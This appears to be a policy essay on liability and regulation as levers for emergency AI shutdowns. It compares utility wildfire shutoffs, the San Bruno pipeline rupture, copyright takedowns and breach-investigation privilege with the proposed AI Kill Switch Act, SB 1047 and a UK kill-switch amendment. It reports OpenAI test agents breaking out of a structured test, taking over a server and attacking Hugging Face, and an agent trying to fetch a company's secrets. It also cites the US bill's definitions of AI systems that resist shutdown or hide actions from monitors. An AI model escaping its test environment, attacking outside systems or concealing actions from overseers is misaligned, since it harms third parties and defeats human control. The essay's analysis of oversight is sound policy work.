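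Strict liability for fires can produce too many shutoffs if the utility owes little for the outages. Suppose a shutoff costs the utility $5 million and its customers $100 million, and would prevent a fire that does $10 billion of damage. If the utility expects to pay for the whole fire but none of its customers' losses, it cuts the power once the chance of a fire passes 0.05%. Society gains from the shutoff only when the chance passes about 1%. AI operators currently have too little reason to shut down, because they expect to pay for so little of the harm. If legislators greatly increased that share and also gave operators good-faith protection, operators could shut down AI services that many people depend on too often.

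PG&E's change of policy also followed new regulation. CPUC's *Resolution ESRB-8* (2018), adopted that July, set notice requirements for shutoffs and confirmed that utilities had legal authority to cut power to prevent fires. After the 2017 fires, legislators required every utility to submit a wildfire plan, starting in 2019. These measures made shutoffs easier to justify, but PG&E still decided when to cut the power.

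Experts interviewed for *Safety Standards on California Utilities* thought that liability had influenced utilities far more than penalties had. PG&E's case supports this view. It pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire and was fined $3.5 million, about 0.01% of the $30 billion it faced in claims. PG&E still had reason to avoid another fire while bankrupt, because claims that arise during a bankruptcy are generally paid before older ones under US law. Michael Wara, a Stanford energy law expert, told NPR Illinois (2023) that PG&E's bankruptcy had put other utilities on notice that they needed a shutoff plan.

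In 2019, California created a fund that helps utilities pay wildfire claims above $1 billion a year. The fund was originally $21 billion, and another $18 billion was added in 2025, according to Boston 25 News' *California Legislature to vote on wildfire reforms*. A utility that acted unreasonably has to repay the fund, but the repayment is generally capped if the utility holds a state safety certificate. Edison's profit rose from $1.3 billion in 2024 to $4.5 billion in 2025, even though investigators found that its equipment had started that year's deadly Eaton fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers kill wildfire bill after utility complaints* (2026). The utilities still want less liability, and a state report recommended in April 2026 that California stop applying inverse condemnation to them. Legislators had not agreed to either by September. A utility that expects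 the fund to pay has less financial reason to cut the power, so its caution depends more on the regulator.

### Hawaiian Electric and the Lahaina fire

Hawaiian Electric supplies 95% of Hawaii's residents. In the summer of 2023 it had no plan for preventive shutoffs, although fire victims could sue it for negligence and it had seen what happened to PG&E. According to Civil Beat's *The Power Was Out Before the Fires Started* (2023), its chief executive, Shelee Kimura, later told Congress that the company had studied California's approach and rejected it because the risk in the islands seemed different. She also cited the danger to people who rely on electric medical equipment.

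Forecasters warned of dangerous winds four days before the Maui fires, the Press Herald reported. Hawaiian Electric took some precautions but left the power on. Early on August 8, part of Lahaina lost power, and the company restored it. At about 6:30 a.m., two broken strands of live wire touched and dropped molten material onto dry plants, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *HECO releases report on outbreak of 2023 Lahaina fire* (2024). Hawaiian Electric (2023) told Congress that the last transmission line serving the area tripped at 6:39 a.m. and that power did not return until August 11.

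Firefighters worked on the blaze for several hours and declared it out. After they left, it rekindled in a nearby gully and spread through the town, killing 102 people and destroying more than 2,200 structures. By then the lines had been without power for hours. Shutting them off nine minutes after the first spark was fast by the standards of any industry, but only a shutoff before the spark could have prevented the fire. The decision to restore power that morning resembles OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on July 7, 2026, two days after finding that its agents had taken over a server.

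Following a wave of lawsuits, Hawaiian Electric introduced preventive power shutoffs on July 1, 2024, less than 11 months after the 2023 Maui fire. It later agreed to pay half of a $4 billion settlement, according to Maui Now.

| Utility | Main liability for burned property | Its own disastrous fires | First move towards large preventive shutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDG&E | Strict | 2007 | Asked for approval in 2008 |
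| PG&E | Strict | 2017 and 2018 | Cut power to more than a million customers in 2019 |
| Hawaiian Electric | Negligence | 2023 | Introduced a shutoff plan in 2024 |

The difference between California's strict liability and Hawaii's weaker rule probably doesn't explain why utilities adopted shutoffs. PG&E had been under strict liability for two decades before its large shutoffs, while Hawaiian Electric adopted them under the weaker rule within a year of its disaster. Each company acted soon after a disaster of its own, when it faced enormous claims, public anger and closer attention from regulators. Three companies are too few to show which of these pressures led to the shutoffs.

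One explanation comes from the stop-or-wait model, in which making an operator pay a larger share of the harm has almost no effect if its planners think the chance of an emergency is close to zero. According to *Safety Standards on California Utilities*, Wara believes that US utilities have tended not to take enough precautions until they have caused a catastrophic fire themselves. He told NPR Illinois that shutoff plans are inexpensive compared with stronger poles and lines, so price was probably not the main obstacle.

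AI developers use similar technology and hire from the same small group of engineers, so they may learn from one another more easily than the utilities did. But the utilities also used similar technology, and PG&E still resisted stricter rules for years after SDG&E's fire.

### San Bruno and the federal valve rule

A burst gas pipeline more closely resembles an AI agent that is already attacking someone, because gas keeps feeding the fire until the company closes the valves. At 6:11 p.m. on September 9, 2010, a 30-inch PG&E pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes.

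When PG&E's gas pipeline ruptured, the danger was immediately obvious. The first emergency call came within seconds, and firefighters saw the explosion from their station 300 yards away. PG&E still took 95 minutes to stop the gas, according to the NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), the federal accident investigators' report. The pipeline had no automatic or remote-control valves, so employees had to close valves by hand. PG&E's control system could not quickly show where the break was, and its procedures did not put one person in charge.

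A larger expected payment could have done little to speed up the response that evening, because the people responding already had every reason to hurry but lacked the means to act faster. It might have led PG&E to buy better valves years earlier. But PG&E could already expect lawsuits after a deadly explosion, and it had handled two earlier accidents badly. During a 1981 leak in San Francisco, it first sent employees who had neither the training nor the tools to close the valves. When one of its pipelines exploded in Rancho Cordova in 2008, it first sent someone unqualified.

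PG&E may have underestimated how much harm faster valves would prevent. Around 2006 one of its engineers wrote in a memo that the duration of a gas fire has "little or nothing to do with human safety or property damage." He told a hearing after the San Bruno explosion that he had relied on industry research, which found that most of the damage occurs in the first 30 seconds, according to LAist. If he had been right, faster valves would have prevented almost no harm, and fear of lawsuits would have given the company little reason to buy them. But the NTSB concluded that the long delay in shutting off the gas had made the property damage worse and put residents and emergency workers in greater danger.

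Regulation had failed too. The NTSB found that state and federal regulators had exempted older pipelines from a pressure test that would probably have revealed the faulty weld, and that the CPUC had missed serious weaknesses in PG&E's safety program. The NTSB recommended automatic or remote-control valves in populated areas. It also told PG&E to name one person to take command in an emergency, write checklists, and hold regular drills.

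The federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), issued its valve rule in April 2022, more than 11 years after the San Bruno explosion. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2022) requires automatic or remote-control valves, or equivalent technology, on most new or entirely replaced pipelines at least 6 inches wide. The pipe that exploded dated from 1956, so the rule would not cover a similar pipe until its owner replaced it. PHMSA (2024) amended the regulation after a federal appeals court ruled on it.

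The rule also sets a deadline. PHMSA's *Valve Installation & Rupture Detection Standards* (2022), a set of slides summarising the rule, says that an operator that learns of a possible rupture must act as soon as practicable and within 30 minutes. Under the regulation itself, the operator has 30 minutes to close the valves after identifying the rupture, so the limit excludes some of the time spent working out what has happened. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for severe alerts, by contrast, includes the investigation.

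The valve rule could eventually provide the evidence that the wildfire cases lack. Many companies will own both new pipelines that must meet the standard and old ones that don't, and they face the same liability for both. If they close valves much faster on the new lines, the requirement is the most likely reason, although investigators would have to allow for other differences between the two.

### Copyright complaints

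Copyright is the closest example of liability working without regulation, because no regulator in the United States orders websites to remove pirated films. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects websites from liability if they act promptly on complaints, even mistaken ones, so leaving a film up is riskier than removing it.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is based on interviews with copyright owners, websites and other companies involved in copyright removal requests, and on a review of large samples of those requests. About 28% of the requests in the main sample were questionable, and Google acted on 97.5% of the requests it received, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. If both figures describe the same requests, Google acted on at least 91% of the questionable ones, even if every request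 it refused was questionable.

The companies achieve this volume by using software both to send complaints and to respond to them, so often nobody looks at the material. Joe Karaganis, one of the study's authors, told TorrentFreak that people who wrote complaints by hand made even more mistakes on average than the software. Requiring a human to write each complaint would therefore not solve the problem unless someone at the receiving end also checked it.

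Critics dispute how far the findings apply. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample came from a public archive containing mostly complaints sent to Google. A post on a University of Akron blog calls the study narrow and misleading. A questionable complaint can still be valid, so the 28% figure doesn't measure the share of removals that were wrong. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) notes that websites also sometimes leave material up after a valid complaint, and that a complete picture would have to include those cases.

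The study is better evidence about mistakes than about speed, because it did not compare American websites with similar ones that had no such law. But websites that remove nearly everything people complain about evidently don't deliberate for long. A cloud provider with the same incentives might treat complaints about AI agents similarly. If it received 1,000 complaints a year and followed the pattern at Google, it would suspend customers over about 255 questionable complaints. A suspension can stop a customer's whole business, which is far more damage than removing a link usually does.

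A cloud provider also has less evidence for judging a complaint. Anyone can compare a film with the original, even if its legal status is unclear, but a provider usually can't look inside a customer's virtual machine. It can check within minutes whether the machine is sending traffic to the person complaining. A rule that made the provider's legal protection depend on that check would prevent some of the mistakes that automation causes.

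### Lawyers and data breaches

Fear of lawsuits can also slow a company's next shutdown by limiting what it learns from the last emergency. After hackers steal personal data, the people affected may sue the company that held it. Their lawyers can usually demand the company's internal documents but generally can't obtain its confidential communications with its own lawyers. Companies therefore often put lawyers in charge of the investigation, hoping to keep the findings confidential. In 2018, lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 cyber incidents.

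*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. Of the 23 lawyers questioned, none always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than one time in 20, because it would have to list "all the screw ups."

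Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator recommends nine improvements and the company makes three, a later victim can point to the other six as evidence of negligence. Investigators often had to explain their advice by telephone or rely on lawyers to relay it, and the lawyers sometimes got it wrong. Without a written record, technical staff found it harder to persuade managers to pay for improvements, and the advice could be lost when employees left.

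These precautions can slow the response while an attack is still under way. One investigator said that protecting confidentiality "slows communications at every level." Another warned that evidence can disappear while investigators wait for a lawyer to pass on a question. Some lawyers preferred to hire a security firm that had never worked for the client, because a court would then be more likely to keep its work confidential. But the new firm had to learn the client's network during the emergency. Most lawyers let investigators make routine technical requests directly, and some let work begin before the contract was ready, so the precautions may interfere less with stopping an attack than with preventing the next one.

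Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Some interviewees suspected that lawyers exaggerated the importance of confidentiality to keep control of profitable work. But the timing supports the view that liability matters. Two court decisions, the first in 2020, made it harder to keep breach reports confidential. One lawyer recalled that about three-quarters of cases had produced a written report before the first decision, and that at least three-quarters now did not. Courts have continued to question these claims of confidentiality, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*.

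Regulation sometimes encouraged companies to document breaches. Some lawyers said they might commission a report for a heavily regulated client, to show the regulator that the client had responded properly. The payment card industry's own rules require a certified investigator to establish the facts after certain breaches. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping a company's response to a breach confidential, whoever ran it, but requiring the company to preserve and disclose specific technical evidence. Victims could still prove their case, and engineers could write down what went wrong.

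OpenAI's experience shows why this matters for shutdowns. The leaders who responded to the July 5 alert did not know about the message board that another team had found in May. Nobody has suggested that lawyers caused this, but a lawyer who limited the May findings to a small group would have had the same effect. OpenAI and Hugging Face later published detailed accounts of the attack, so the risk of lawsuits doesn't always keep companies quiet. But both accounts came after a public incident, and a company has much less reason to publish what it learned from an emergency that nobody outside the company noticed.

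Most of the people interviewed doubted that fear of lawsuits stopped companies from testing their security before a breach. They thought the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the risk that a plaintiff would later find the results. AI developers might likewise run shutdown drills despite the risk of lawsuits. But they may have less to gain from testing, because a hacked company suffers much of the damage itself, while a developer whose agent attacks a stranger may not.

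### How the cases compare with an AI shutdown

| Emergency | Warning time | Visibility of the danger | Harm from stopping | Who gets sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines in high wind | Usually days | Everyone sees the weather; few can tell which line will fail | Severe, especially for people on medical equipment | The utility whose line starts the fire |
| Burst gas pipeline | Little or none before the explosion | Obvious to neighbours, less so in the control room | Customers may lose their gas supply | The pipeline company |
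| Pirated film on a website | The complaint arrives after the upload | Anyone can look at the film | Usually small, but lawful material may disappear | The uploader, and the website if it loses its protection |
| Data breach | Often none | The attacker tries to hide | Lost business while systems are offline | The company that held the data |
| Attack by an AI agent | From none to several weeks | Developers may see it if they monitor; hosts usually can't | From one lost job to every tenant in a building | Unsettled, but the developer is the likeliest target |

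Like an electricity company, a developer testing dangerous models often knows in advance when the danger will be highest, because the developer chooses when to run the test and how far to reduce the safeguards. It can act before anything goes wrong, for instance by postponing the test until the monitors work. Once an agent escapes, the developer may have only minutes to respond, and it needs the equipment and clear command that PG&E lacked at San Bruno.

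Stopping a research job also does much less harm than cutting the power to a city, so California's excessive shutoffs are a weak argument against making developers liable for their own experiments. They are a stronger argument against making a cloud provider strictly liable for its customers' agents while protecting it from suits over the services it interrupts, since some of those customers may be hospitals.

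The wildfire and pipeline cases became famous because something went wrong, so they probably make liability look less effective than it is. A pipeline company that bought remote-control valves because it feared lawsuits, and closed them in five minutes, would attract little attention. A fairer test would compare many companies' response times, including in emergencies that ended well. AI companies could supply such data if they recorded when each severe alert arrived and when they stopped the job.

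So far, it has also been easier to identify who is responsible for a Californian wildfire than for harm caused by an AI. Investigators can often trace a wildfire to a particular power line, whose owner is known. By contrast, Hugging Face couldn't tell from its own records whose model had attacked it. If most victims never learned whom to sue, an AI developer would expect to pay for only a small share of the harm, even under California's strict rule.

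## Shutdown duties and orders set by government

A government can act before a victim has found out whom to sue. It can require operators to prepare for an emergency shutdown, or issue a shutdown order, a binding instruction to stop or restrict an AI system. The United States has forced one developer to withdraw two models, using a law meant for exports. American and British legislators have since proposed powers designed specifically for AI shutdowns.

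### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were unusually good at hacking. According to a press release from the office of California congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down.

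The order was based on what the models could do, so nobody had to prove an injury or win a lawsuit first. But Anthropic went 19 days without income from its two best models, and customers who had built products on them had to use something else. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year from its models, a fifth of it from two models that it has to withdraw. Nineteen days would cost it about $520 million in revenue, less whatever its customers spent on its older models instead. That is slightly more than the total harm in the base example, so a mistaken order can do as much damage as a real emergency.

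Export law is also a poor tool for most emergencies because it controls who may receive a technology. For example, the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was running inside OpenAI, which had no plans to supply it to anyone.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23. It would apply to a company only if the company

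- operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, or a product that incorporates one;
- offers that technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar; and
- earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down altogether. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated responses, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. This last option could greatly reduce the losses from a shutdown, since a hospital, for example, could switch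 to last year's model instead of having to stop that work.

The bill requires companies to have an off-switch, but it doesn't require them to run drills, keep someone on duty who is authorized to use it, or monitor their agents. In July, OpenAI had a way to stop its test runs but was slow to use it. The Secretary would publish standards for shutting systems down, but companies wouldn't have to follow them.

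The government could issue an order after any of four kinds of "covered incident":

- an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- behaviour that its developer or operator didn't intend kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor or an off-switch;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

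The last two require no damage, so the government could in principle act before any occurs. They are also very broad. A coding agent that skipped a required test and hid this from its monitor would meet the definition, even though that would not warrant a federal order.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident "has occurred." A strong suspicion would not be enough. Under the bill's text, a credible risk is relevant only to the graduated responses that companies must be able to carry out, although Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter quoted by the Office of Ted Lieu, describes the bill as letting the government act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm."

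The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its logs, warn users, and confirm that it had obeyed, all "as soon as practicable." The government would check compliance by audit or inspection. The bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself, so an official who wanted a fast shutdown would need to write a deadline into the order.

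A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. Within 60 days of receiving the order, the company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Keeping the order in force makes sense in a real emergency, because a developer could otherwise keep its agent running for several more days just by appealing. After a false alarm, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could lose about $960 million over the seven days allowed for the request and the answer, and the bill doesn't provide for compensation.

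### The 15-day report

A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, which is too slow to help anyone decide whether to order a shutdown. The emergency in the base example lasts 50 hours, so a company that noticed it at the start could report it almost 13 days after it ended. The report would be more useful for learning from past incidents, which is the purpose the sponsors give.

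The 15 days start only when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a developer without monitors would have less to report. The bill shares this weakness with a negligence rule that punishes only operators who knew of the danger.

Victims might not learn anything from the reports either, because the bill exempts what companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. The bill doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over the same facts in a lawsuit, but a victim has to know whom to sue first.

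### Lawsuits under the Act

The bill creates no private right to sue. If a developer ignored an order and its agent then injured a patient, the government could penalise the developer, but the patient would have to rely on existing law, such as negligence.

The bill also does not protect companies from lawsuits by customers. A company that obeyed an order would probably be safe anyway, since US contract law generally excuses people from promises that the government has forbidden them to keep. A company that shut down on its own an hour before the order would not have that excuse and would have to rely on its contract. An operator worried about its customers might therefore prefer to wait for an order, although the government usually learns of an emergency later than the operator does. Protecting companies that shut down in good faith before an order would remove this reason to wait.

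### Whether the Act reaches landlords, clouds and the July attack

A data-centre landlord almost certainly falls outside the bill. It neither operates the AI systems in its building nor offers them to anyone.

Whether the bill would cover a cloud provider depends on what the provider sells. One that offers a developer's model through its own hosted service probably operates a product incorporating the model, and the bill would cover it if that business brought in $500 million a year. A provider that only rents out machines could argue that its customers operate whatever runs on them, so the bill would probably not have covered Modal, the cloud provider that OpenAI's agents used as a base. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology every year and might try to extend them to providers that only rent out machines, but a court could reject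 the new definitions if they differed too much from the conditions Congress wrote.

OpenAI easily meets the conditions because of the models it sells. The July attack is less clearly a covered incident. Ted Lieu's office names it as one of two events whose problems the bill addresses. But the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and the agents were taking a structured test when they broke out.

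The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the public internet is not one. OpenAI could point to the words "other structured testing," which the definition of red-teaming doesn't limit, and say that the runs remained tests wherever the agents went. An official might have to settle this question during an attack. The text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and a week before OpenAI learned that its models were responsible, so the drafters probably didn't have this case in mind.

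Some exclusion for tests is necessary. Developers try to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and they would do this less if every success triggered a federal report. Legislators could keep the exclusion but end it as soon as a system being tested reaches a computer whose owner hasn't agreed to take part.

Even with that change, the bill would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The government could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its agents between July 11 and 13, because nobody had connected them with the break-in. An earlier report might have prevented the attack. Staff found agents misbehaving on June 27, but even if that had counted as a covered incident, the report would not have been due until July 12, the day after the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

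### Penalties measured against revenue

A company that broke the Act's rules would face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of the violation. The maximum would rise to $20 million a day for disobeying an order or failing to carry out the steps that follow one. The same penalty would be a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one.

| Annual revenue from the technology | Average daily revenue | $2 million penalty | $20 million penalty |
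|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 1.5 times daily revenue | 15 times daily revenue |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 10% of daily revenue | Equal to daily revenue |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 1.5% of daily revenue | 15% of daily revenue |

A company at the $500 million threshold could not defy an order for long. At $50 billion, a company ordered to shut down everything would lose far more by obeying than by paying the penalty. The gap is smaller if the order covers only one model or one account. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that then defied a court order could be held in contempt. But a lawsuit takes time, and the daily penalty is supposed to make a company obey before a judge gets involved.

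A penalty set as a share of revenue would grow in proportion to the company's size. The EU's AI Act takes this approach for developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest US daily penalty.

A daily penalty also suits a slow violation better than an emergency. An operator that obeyed an order after 20 hours might owe the same $20 million as one that took two. Spread evenly over the day, the penalty would be about $830,000 an hour. The operator in the base example expects to pay victims $500,000 for each hour of a real emergency, so the top penalty would more than double its cost of waiting. That increase is worthwhile, but it applies only once the order arrives and only if the operator expects the government to collect.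 The Secretary must first hold a hearing and consider the company's good faith, its previous violations and whether it disclosed the problem itself. A company can also escape a penalty for a technical defect by fixing it within 30 days of discovering it. Legislators should ensure this doesn't excuse an off-switch that fails during an attack.

TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* described the bill in September as still at a very early stage. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Its sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, so a similar bill could well be introduced later.

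### California's SB 1047 and computing clusters

California came close to putting shutdown duties on cloud providers two years earlier. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in August 2024. It is best known for its duties on developers, who would have had to be able to shut down their largest models and to describe in advance when they would do so. It also covered operators of computing clusters, defined as sets of closely connected machines capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which required tens of thousands of the leading AI chips of the time.

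The cluster duties applied when a customer used enough computing to train a very large model. The operator would have had to

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for;
- assess whether it intended to train such a model, and check again before each further use on that scale;
- keep a log of the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, and when;
- keep records of how it had carried out these duties for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request; and
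- be able to promptly shut down any of its machines that the customer was using to train or run models.

The last duty would have reached the cloud providers that the AI Kill Switch Act probably misses. But the bill would have required a provider only to be able to shut a customer down, not to do so when a hospital telephoned at 1 a.m. The duty also depended on how much computing a customer used, and an agent can attack a hospital from a single rented machine.

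The records might have mattered more than the shutdown switch, because investigators could have used them to find out whose model was behind an attack and therefore who should pay for it. The fines were small by comparison. A cluster operator would have owed at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, up to a total of $10 million for related violations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models, which might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which California enacted the following year, placed no comparable duties on cluster operators.

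### The UK proposal to shut down data centres

British legislators proposed giving shutdown orders directly to data centre owners through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would extend Britain's existing cybersecurity rules to data centres. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the rules would cover a data centre whose computers can draw at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses it only for its own business. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise these data centres.

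Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put forward a shutdown clause with help from ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI. The UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) lists 11 other MPs from several parties as sponsors. The government did not endorse the clause, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a longer version that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed in the House of Lords.

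The Lords version would let the government make regulations giving a minister power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system in wide use, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important networks, and that this was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The British minister could act before the worst harm occurred, whereas the US bill requires an incident that has already occurred. But the minister could act only to prevent a catastrophe, so the attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly not have qualified.

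Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the amendment would require companies to prepare for shutdown orders. Data-centre operators and companies deploying AI widely would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, maintain secure channels for receiving orders from the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. Before resuming after a shutdown, an operator would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat. A similar condition might have delayed OpenAI's restart on July 7.

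Failing to meet the requirements on readiness or on resuming operations would be a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. The amendment doesn't expressly make it a crime to disobey a shutdown order, although the regulations could add this. The regulations could also let officials close premises or turn systems off themselves if they reasonably believed that someone was committing an offence or was about to.

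If officials turned off an operator's systems, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements or order compensation. Sobel's version gives this right only when officials use their enforcement powers. A landlord that cut the power as soon as it received an order would therefore have a less certain claim than one that had to be forced, when it should have the stronger claim. The Lords version renumbered the paragraphs without updating the cross-references, so it is even less clear when an operator could apply. Neither version mentions innocent tenants, who could lose the most when the power to a whole building is cut.

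If the government ordered a shutdown, the minister, rather than the data centre's landlord, would need to know what the tenants' machines were doing. The power would cover only data centres and systems that Britain can control. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said on X that the power would help if attackers were using UK data centres, according to Computer Weekly. It would have done little against agents running on OpenAI's machines in another country.

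### The UK government's answer

The government rejected the idea on September 11, 2026. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off." The spokesperson said that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, that companies were responsible for making their products safe, and that the bill would already improve the security of essential services, including data centres.

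The first argument holds for models that run abroad, which include nearly all the most capable ones, but it doesn't answer the case for an emergency power over data centres in Britain. If an agent is attacking hospitals from a data centre in Slough, cutting power to the site helps those hospitals even if similar models remain available in California. A better objection would have been that the bill already lets ministers give directions to regulated companies on national security grounds. But it is debatable whether such a direction could close a data centre, and Clement-Jones maintained that the government lacked a clear power to order an emergency shutdown.

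A week earlier, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On October 12 the government announced a package of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that the package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

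A week later the government proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the amendment's stated purpose was to help officials understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The government left the details to later regulations and a consultation with industry, according to the same report.

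Two commentators disagree about how far the new clause goes, though neither describes a power to order a shutdown. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The clause could cover a foreign developer because a British energy company or data centre relied on its model. Smith worries that developers might keep their best models out of Britain, and cites research finding that they had already delayed or withheld 7% of releases there compared with the United States. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause does too little. The clause lets the government gather information about an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and when an MP asked for an example,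 the minister said he might have to write to her.

The bill is close to becoming law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and the Lords will take up the Commons' response on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the government still plans to pass the bill, and that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that humans must always keep control of AI. The government has not committed to a separate AI bill, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

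The bill's reporting deadlines may affect shutdowns sooner than any power to order one. Regulated companies, including cloud providers and data centres, would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both, and companies would have to tell affected customers after the full report. These deadlines would give officials a much better chance than the US bill's 15 days of connecting an attack at one company with strange behaviour at another while it is still going on.

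But these duties fall mainly on companies that run essential services, which are more likely to be an agent's victims than its developers. Miller adds that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. His own company's monitoring caught an AI agent trying to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but its defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident to report. OpenAI's alert of June 27 was a similar warning.

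## Liability and regulation compared as levers

A lawsuit over a late shutdown can begin only after someone has been hurt, while officials must learn of the danger before they can order a shutdown. Which works better depends on the decision legislators want to change. An operator decides months in advance whether to pay for a working off-switch, and someone on duty decides in minutes whether to use it. If officials order a shutdown, the operator only has to decide whether to obey.

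### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability and regulation by asking four questions:

- Does the company or the regulator know more about the risk?
- Could the company pay for the harm it might do?
- Would anyone sue it?
- What does each system cost to run?

The usual textbook example of a risk suited to liability is a woman cutting down a tree in her garden. She can see which way it leans, she can probably pay for a neighbour's fence, and everyone knows who did it. Requiring a permit for every tree would cost more than the occasional lawsuit. Air pollution is better suited to regulation, because victims rarely know whose chimney made them ill. Shavell concluded that society had chosen between liability and regulation in a broadly sensible way, regulating dangers to health and the environment most heavily.

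A developer knows best how to design an off-switch for its own systems, but a regulator can test one without that knowledge by asking the developer to stop a job and timing the shutdown. A regulator can also collect incident reports from every company, so it may know things that no single company does. If companies underestimate a danger they share, as US utilities seem to have done with wildfires, a required standard can correct the mistake.

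Regulation also has an advantage when operators could not pay for the harm they cause or might never be sued. A small operator may have too little to lose to bother with a switch, and victims may never find out whose system harmed them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI developers reveal so little about their testing and safety measures that it is hard to establish who should be liable. Testing the switches of five leading developers every quarter would take only 20 tests a year, though testing every data centre would cost far more.

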